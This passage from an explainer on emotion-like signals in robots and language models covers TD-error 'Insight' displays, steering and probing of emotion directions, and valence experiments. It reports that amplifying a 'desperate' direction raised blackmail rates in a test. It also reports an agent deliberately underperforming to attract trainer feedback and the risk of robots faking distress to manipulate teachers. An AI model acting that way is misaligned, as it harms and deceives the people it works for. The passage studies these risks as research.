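| 100 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The numbers are the same for a reward and a penalty. If the robot hit a vase three times and reached the exit 100 times, its average error would be nine times as large at the vase as at the exit, although the penalty and the reward are both one point. The robot may also have to learn about the same vase repeatedly, because it stores a separate value for each combination of square, direction and cleaned patches. If it could approach one vase from four sides, with four combinations of cleaned patches, it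 would have 16 action values to correct.

The word "trauma" also reverses what the error means. A large error at a vase shows that the robot did not fully expect the penalty, and a robot that remembered the penalty perfectly would have no error. If a researcher removed the penalty from the stored values, so that the robot valued the vase's square like bare floor, the robot would no longer avoid the vase, and its "trauma" signal would return to full strength at the next collision. The robot's caution comes from its action values, which Insight doesn't display.

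Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a trauma signal could explain why a robot avoids an empty corner where an obstacle once stood. But the robot produces no new error about the corner while it stays away, so its teacher would need a record of the earlier peaks or a display of the low action values that keep it away now.

### True numbers with misleading names

An Insight display that correctly shows the average absolute TD error is accurate for the delivery robot, the faulty robot and the robot that has just broken a vase. Viewers make errors when they draw conclusions from a signal's name. "Insight" suggests that the robot has understood something, and "trauma" suggests a lasting memory of harm.

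"Surprise" would fit all three cases better, since each robot got something different from what it predicted. Hilpert and colleagues compare the signal to a "surprise detector" once the robot has mastered its task. However, a teacher who thinks the robot isn't learning may not be reassured to hear that it is surprised. The name "Insight" addresses that worry directly, but the number isn't enough to show that the robot has had an insight.

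A teacher who sees only the robot will not know how the researchers qualify its signal. They call it a preliminary proxy and do not claim that a TD error is an emotion or the same as human insight. They chose the five-step window by hand for this grid, and say that Insight still needs testing on more complex tasks, such as handling objects, and on tasks with frequent rewards. They also expect that teachers with different levels of expertise may need other signals, and that people from different cultures and neurodiverse people may interpret an "Aha!" moment differently.

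### Undeserved trust and feedback

Hilpert and colleagues warn that simulated emotions may lead people to think a robot is more sentient or capable than it is. To guard against this, they compute the signal from real learning updates. This prevents a purely decorative display, but people can also trust an accurate signal too much. A teacher who sees frequent "Aha!" moments from the delivery robot may wait for progress that will never come, and would be just as patient with the faulty robot, which needs a repair.

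The other danger they name is manipulation, in which a robot gets more feedback by imitating distress or satisfaction. They tested neither risk. The nearest evidence comes from *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), which used bar graphs rather than emotions. In that study, 51 people trained agents to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing the agents' moves. One display showed how uncertain the agent was, based on how well its past data covered the situation. Another showed its performance compared with earlier games, and a third showed neither.

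People trained for longer and gave more feedback when they saw either the performance graph or the uncertainty graph, and the uncertainty graph drew the most feedback. Agents performed better than with no graph when their trainers saw the performance graph, but worse when their trainers saw the uncertainty graph. Li and colleagues conclude from simulations that trainers may have given poor feedback just to bring the uncertainty down.

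The uncertainty graph was computed from the agent's actual data, so even a true display can attract unhelpful feedback. A teacher who treated Insight as a score could raise it by steering the robot into vases. Nobody has tested whether an emotional face would distract teachers more than a graph does, although a distressed-looking face seems more likely to make people feel they should respond.

An agent can also attract feedback through its behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knox and others in which the agent deliberately acted worse when its trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent's performance was lower.

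### Displays that are themselves trained

The formula for Insight is fixed, so anyone who knows it can work out when the name may mislead people. Teachers' preferences for some expressions will not change the formula, but an agent that learns from their feedback could still exploit it by learning to enter situations in which its expression brings praise.

A designer could instead train a neural network to choose the robot's expressions. If the network were rewarded whenever a teacher responded helpfully, it would learn to make the robot look sad when that brought help, whether or not anything had gone wrong for the robot. Researchers would have no formula to inspect and would need to repeat their tests after further training, because the meaning of an expression could change.

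The same difficulty arises with robots that state their reasoning before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which can be judged from recorded reasoning and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the stated reasoning to help cause the action. To check the latter, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what the robot does, which the paper describes as generally impractical as a direct goal of training.

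*Why2Speak* (2026) nevertheless builds a check of this kind into the reward for a system that decides whether to intervene. A correct decision earns 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. Separate tests compare the stated reason with one decoded from the system's internal activity. The researchers keep these tests out of training, so the system gets no reward for learning to pass them.

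The extra 0.3 points reward a system for depending on its reasoning, even if that reasoning is untrue. A similar bonus would reward a robot when its next move depended on its facial expression. This would turn the expression into a driving signal, but the network might have learned to use the frightened face for something other than danger. To find out whether the frightened face is a response to a patch of lava, a researcher would have to remove the lava and see whether the expression goes away.

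## Emotion and appraisal representations inside language models

Hilpert and colleagues could write a formula for Insight because they knew how their robot learned. A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because nobody writes a formula for emotion into it, researchers search the trained network for patterns of activity that accompany an emotion, then alter those patterns to see what changes.

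A pattern that represents an emotion inside a language model may have nothing to do with what the model will choose. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about people's feelings, so a pattern for fear might represent the fear of a character in a story, the tone of the next sentence, or something that affects the model's own decisions. Only the last of these could help explain the model's preferences.

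### Finding a direction and changing it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. A *direction* is a pattern of change in these numbers, and researchers look for directions that correspond to a concept.

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for passages about contentment and (1, 2) for passages about dread. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new passage with the hidden state (4, 7) has a reading of 4. To *steer* the model, a researcher adds or subtracts some of the direction while the model is running, for example by changing (4, 7) to (1, 7), and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

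Another method is to fit a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a human rating from the hidden state:

predicted rating = v · x + b

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, and v is a list of weights that then serves as the direction.

Both methods can give misleading results. If all the contented passages took place in summer, the direction would partly represent summer. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Steering shows whether a direction has an effect, but any large change to a hidden state disturbs the model, so careful researchers also steer with random directions of the same size for comparison.

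### The emotions of people in a text

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for appraisals. They used 6,800 short accounts of events that had made the writers feel a particular emotion. The writers had also rated each event on many appraisals, including suddenness, urgency, control and relevance to their goals. For example, someone who had baked a strawberry cobbler reported pride and rated the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for "other-agency", the extent to which someone else was responsible.

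Ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters had to pick the emotion of each account's writer from 13 options. They were right about 40% or more of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. The researchers then analysed only the accounts that a model got right.

Researchers used *activation patching* to find where a model computes the emotion. They copied its internal activity for one account into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first account. The critical components were in the middle layers of all ten models, and specifically in layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. When the task was to name the first word of the account, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not the most important for every task.

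Tak and his co-authors then steered Llama 3.2 1B along its appraisal directions. They first removed whatever each direction had in common with the others, so that raising one appraisal would not raise another. At layer 9, the results were much as appraisal theory predicts:

| Change to the appraisals | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
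| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | Pride, with no joy at all |

A general disturbance of the model would not produce a different emotion for each appraisal. But the directions matched their appraisal labels only in part of the network. In early layers, raising pleasantness made joy and pride less common, and in late layers steering had little effect. Tak and colleagues also acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or may result from them.

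Probes don't require a formula for urgency because they use people's ratings instead. But the urgency they measure is that of the writer's situation, much as the meal recommender's appraisals described Sarah's evening. When steering changes the model's answer from joy to pride, it changes the emotion the model attributes to the baker. The experiment doesn't show that pleasantness or urgency affects the model's own choices.

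### From the tone of a text to behaviour

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings linking emotion directions in its Claude models to behaviour. Anthropic identified 171 such directions. Strengthening the "desperate" direction increased blackmail from 22% to 72% in a test, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. The model could also write composed text while the "desperate" direction was highly active, in which case measuring the direction would reveal something that the text does not.

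This result bears more directly on the model's choices than its answers about a baker do, because blackmail is an action the model takes. The two percentages alone can't confirm the label, since a direction called "desperate" might also carry haste or a disregard for rules, and either could lead to blackmail. Attributing the effect to desperation would require evidence that steering toward haste or disregard for rules has less effect.

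Jeong looked for 20 of the 171 emotions in small models that anyone can download. According to a separate emotion classifier, steering changed the tone of the text as expected in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, the smallest model, Jeong steered aggressive text towards "calm". Doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. The text became less angry, but we can't determine from a classifier with seven categories whether "calm" is the best name for the change.

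Jeong also reports that steering raised the internal reading for the intended emotion in every model. This is hardly independent evidence, because steering adds the direction to the same hidden states the reading is taken from.

Opposite emotions did not have opposite directions in any of these models. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In SmolLM2, the model that separated the 20 emotions best, the directions for happy and sad had a similarity of 0.32. The low contrast comes partly from the model's geometry, since even neutral sentences had a similarity of 0.81 with one another. Still, moving a hidden state one unit towards "happy" would also raise its "sad" reading by 0.32, so a display could show mixed emotions when only one had changed.

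Strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent. In one of Jeong's Llama models, *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from about 15 to 1,870 when the steering became ten times stronger. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters who did not know how each text had been steered all recognized the intended shift between joy and anger. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. Output from a model in that condition is weak evidence of its usual priorities.

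Emotion directions have effects that random ones lack. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derived directions from images and injected them into models that process both pictures and text. Here too, the injections changed which emotion the model named. The matching emotion became a more likely answer, and the others became less likely on average. Random directions of the same size did not reproduce this pattern.

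### A choice between two zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a pleasant or unpleasant internal state affects a later choice. They used the method of averages to find one direction for valence from passages describing four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and four negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They removed the main patterns of variation that also occurred in neutral passages.

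In each session, the researchers told a model that it was in one of two zones with meaningless labels, such as K7 and M2, and asked it to write a few sentences about its experience there. The model visited each zone six times. They steered it during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

A language model stores no action values that a researcher could look up for the two zones. Berg and Kaiser therefore measured its preference by how likely it was to name each one:

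choice margin = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The margin is zero if the model is equally likely to name either zone, and 0.69 if it is twice as likely to name the steered one.

Positive steering raised the margin and negative steering lowered it. But steering also changed what the model wrote, and a model that has just described K7 as dreary might avoid it because of that description. Berg and Kaiser ruled this out with a second design, in which the model wrote all its passages without steering. They then ran the same text through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. The model stores the results of this processing in the *KV cache*, which it uses when it continues the text. Every condition had identical text and no steering at the moment of choice, so only the cache differed.

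In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, the margin still rose steadily with the dose over 160 runs. They found robust effects in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Several controls support the label "valence" in the five:

- Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero.
- Directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow also had smaller effects.
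- When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed. Steering therefore did not simply make one label easier to say.
- Most models could still repeat their first passage about a zone accurately, so steering had not just scrambled what they retained about it.

This is strong evidence from intervention, but it doesn't test prediction, because the researchers inserted the valence themselves. They did not read a valence that arose during a task and use it to forecast what the model would do next. Berg and Kaiser describe other research that comes closer. They report that Anthropic's emotion directions both predicted and influenced the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Gilg and others (2026) found a direction for preference itself, which predicts choices across different tasks and can change the choice between two options. A direction for preference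 explains a choice more directly than one for joy or fear, because there is no need to translate an emotion into a ranking.

### Whose state affects the choice

To test whether the model picks K7 because it felt good there, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones instead. Steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering the model's own visits. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested.

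When Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits. But steering changed the model's prediction of Sam's choice at least as much as it changed the model's own choice, although Sam had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which affects the choice between zones no matter who is choosing.

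The evidence therefore fits "it picked K7 because it represents K7 as good" better than "it picked K7 because it felt good there". In this respect, the hidden valence is more like the charger robot's action value for turning left than like a memory of joy. Displaying a happy face whenever K7 came up would help people predict the choice, but would encourage the less accurate explanation that the agent felt good there.

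The connection between valence and choice also depends on training. Berg and Kaiser compared four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive training stages. The valence direction was almost the same in all of them, but it barely affected choices in the base model, which had only learned to continue text. The effect grew mainly during *direct preference optimization*, a stage in which the model trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Valence was close to a read-out signal in the base model, and later training turned it into a driving signal. A valence reading may therefore explain a model's choices much better after further training.

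### Removing a negative state

In their last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. The adjustment steered the model along the valence direction, either positively or negatively, or along a random direction for comparison. The model removed full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It removed positive steering on 4–5% of turns and random steering on about 7%.

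The model did not seek out positive steering to the same degree. It applied full positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in conversations without imposed steering (p = 0.35).

The removals are harder to interpret than the choices between zones because this experiment did not hold the text fixed. The model could see what it had written under negative steering and might have removed the adjustment because its recent answers looked bad. The steering was also active during those turns and could have made a word like "reset" more likely. Comparing removal rates with and without the gloomy text in view would help separate these possibilities.

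In one conversation, the model removed the negative steering and, in the same turn, wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences. The removal doesn't prove that statement false, because even a thermostat removes a state it is set to avoid. Berg and Kaiser argue that valence has some of the same functions in these models as in animals, but they say that their results don't establish that the models experience anything.

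### What models report about their own emotions

*Don't Ask* (2026) tested whether models can reliably describe their internal states by asking them to rate their emotional states with numbers and comparing the ratings with probes of their hidden states. Steering along an emotion direction changed the ratings as expected, so the ratings depend at least partly on internal activity. However, a rating often followed the probe for a different concept more closely than its own. For example, a sadness rating might follow the boredom probe more closely than the sadness probe. Asking for a rating also changed the state being rated. *Don't Ask* concludes that a self-report should not count as a measure unless researchers show that it tracks the state the model was in before the question.

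*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the concern that a model can report a state accurately without the report depending on that state, so agreement between a report and a reading isn't enough either. For example, a model trained always to say that it is calm would be right whenever its "calm" reading was high, but would say the same thing when the reading was low.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets stricter criteria for introspective reports. The report must be accurate, the internal state must help cause it, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. To test the causal link, the researchers change a model's hidden states at different positions while keeping the visible text the same, then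 check whether the model reports a change and gives the right position. Suppose a model steered towards dread writes a gloomy sentence and then says it feels gloomy. Its report would fail these criteria if it was based only on reading that sentence.

### Whether the readings help people

None of these experiments showed people a reading of the model's internal representations and measured whether it helped them understand the model better. People judged some of the steered text for joy and anger, while Jeong used a classifier and Berg and Kaiser used another language model. All of these judgements were about the tone of the text.

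Berg and Kaiser's fixed passages would suit a test of whether valence readings help people predict the model's choice. The passages about the two zones are equally pleasant on average, so people who read only the transcript should do no better than chance. A second group could see the transcript with a valence reading beside each zone, and a third could see shuffled readings, as in the test proposed for the charger robots. The researchers could then ask participants why the model chose as it did. Someone could predict the choice correctly but explain it by saying that the model had enjoyed its visits, which the experiments with Maya and Sam do not support.
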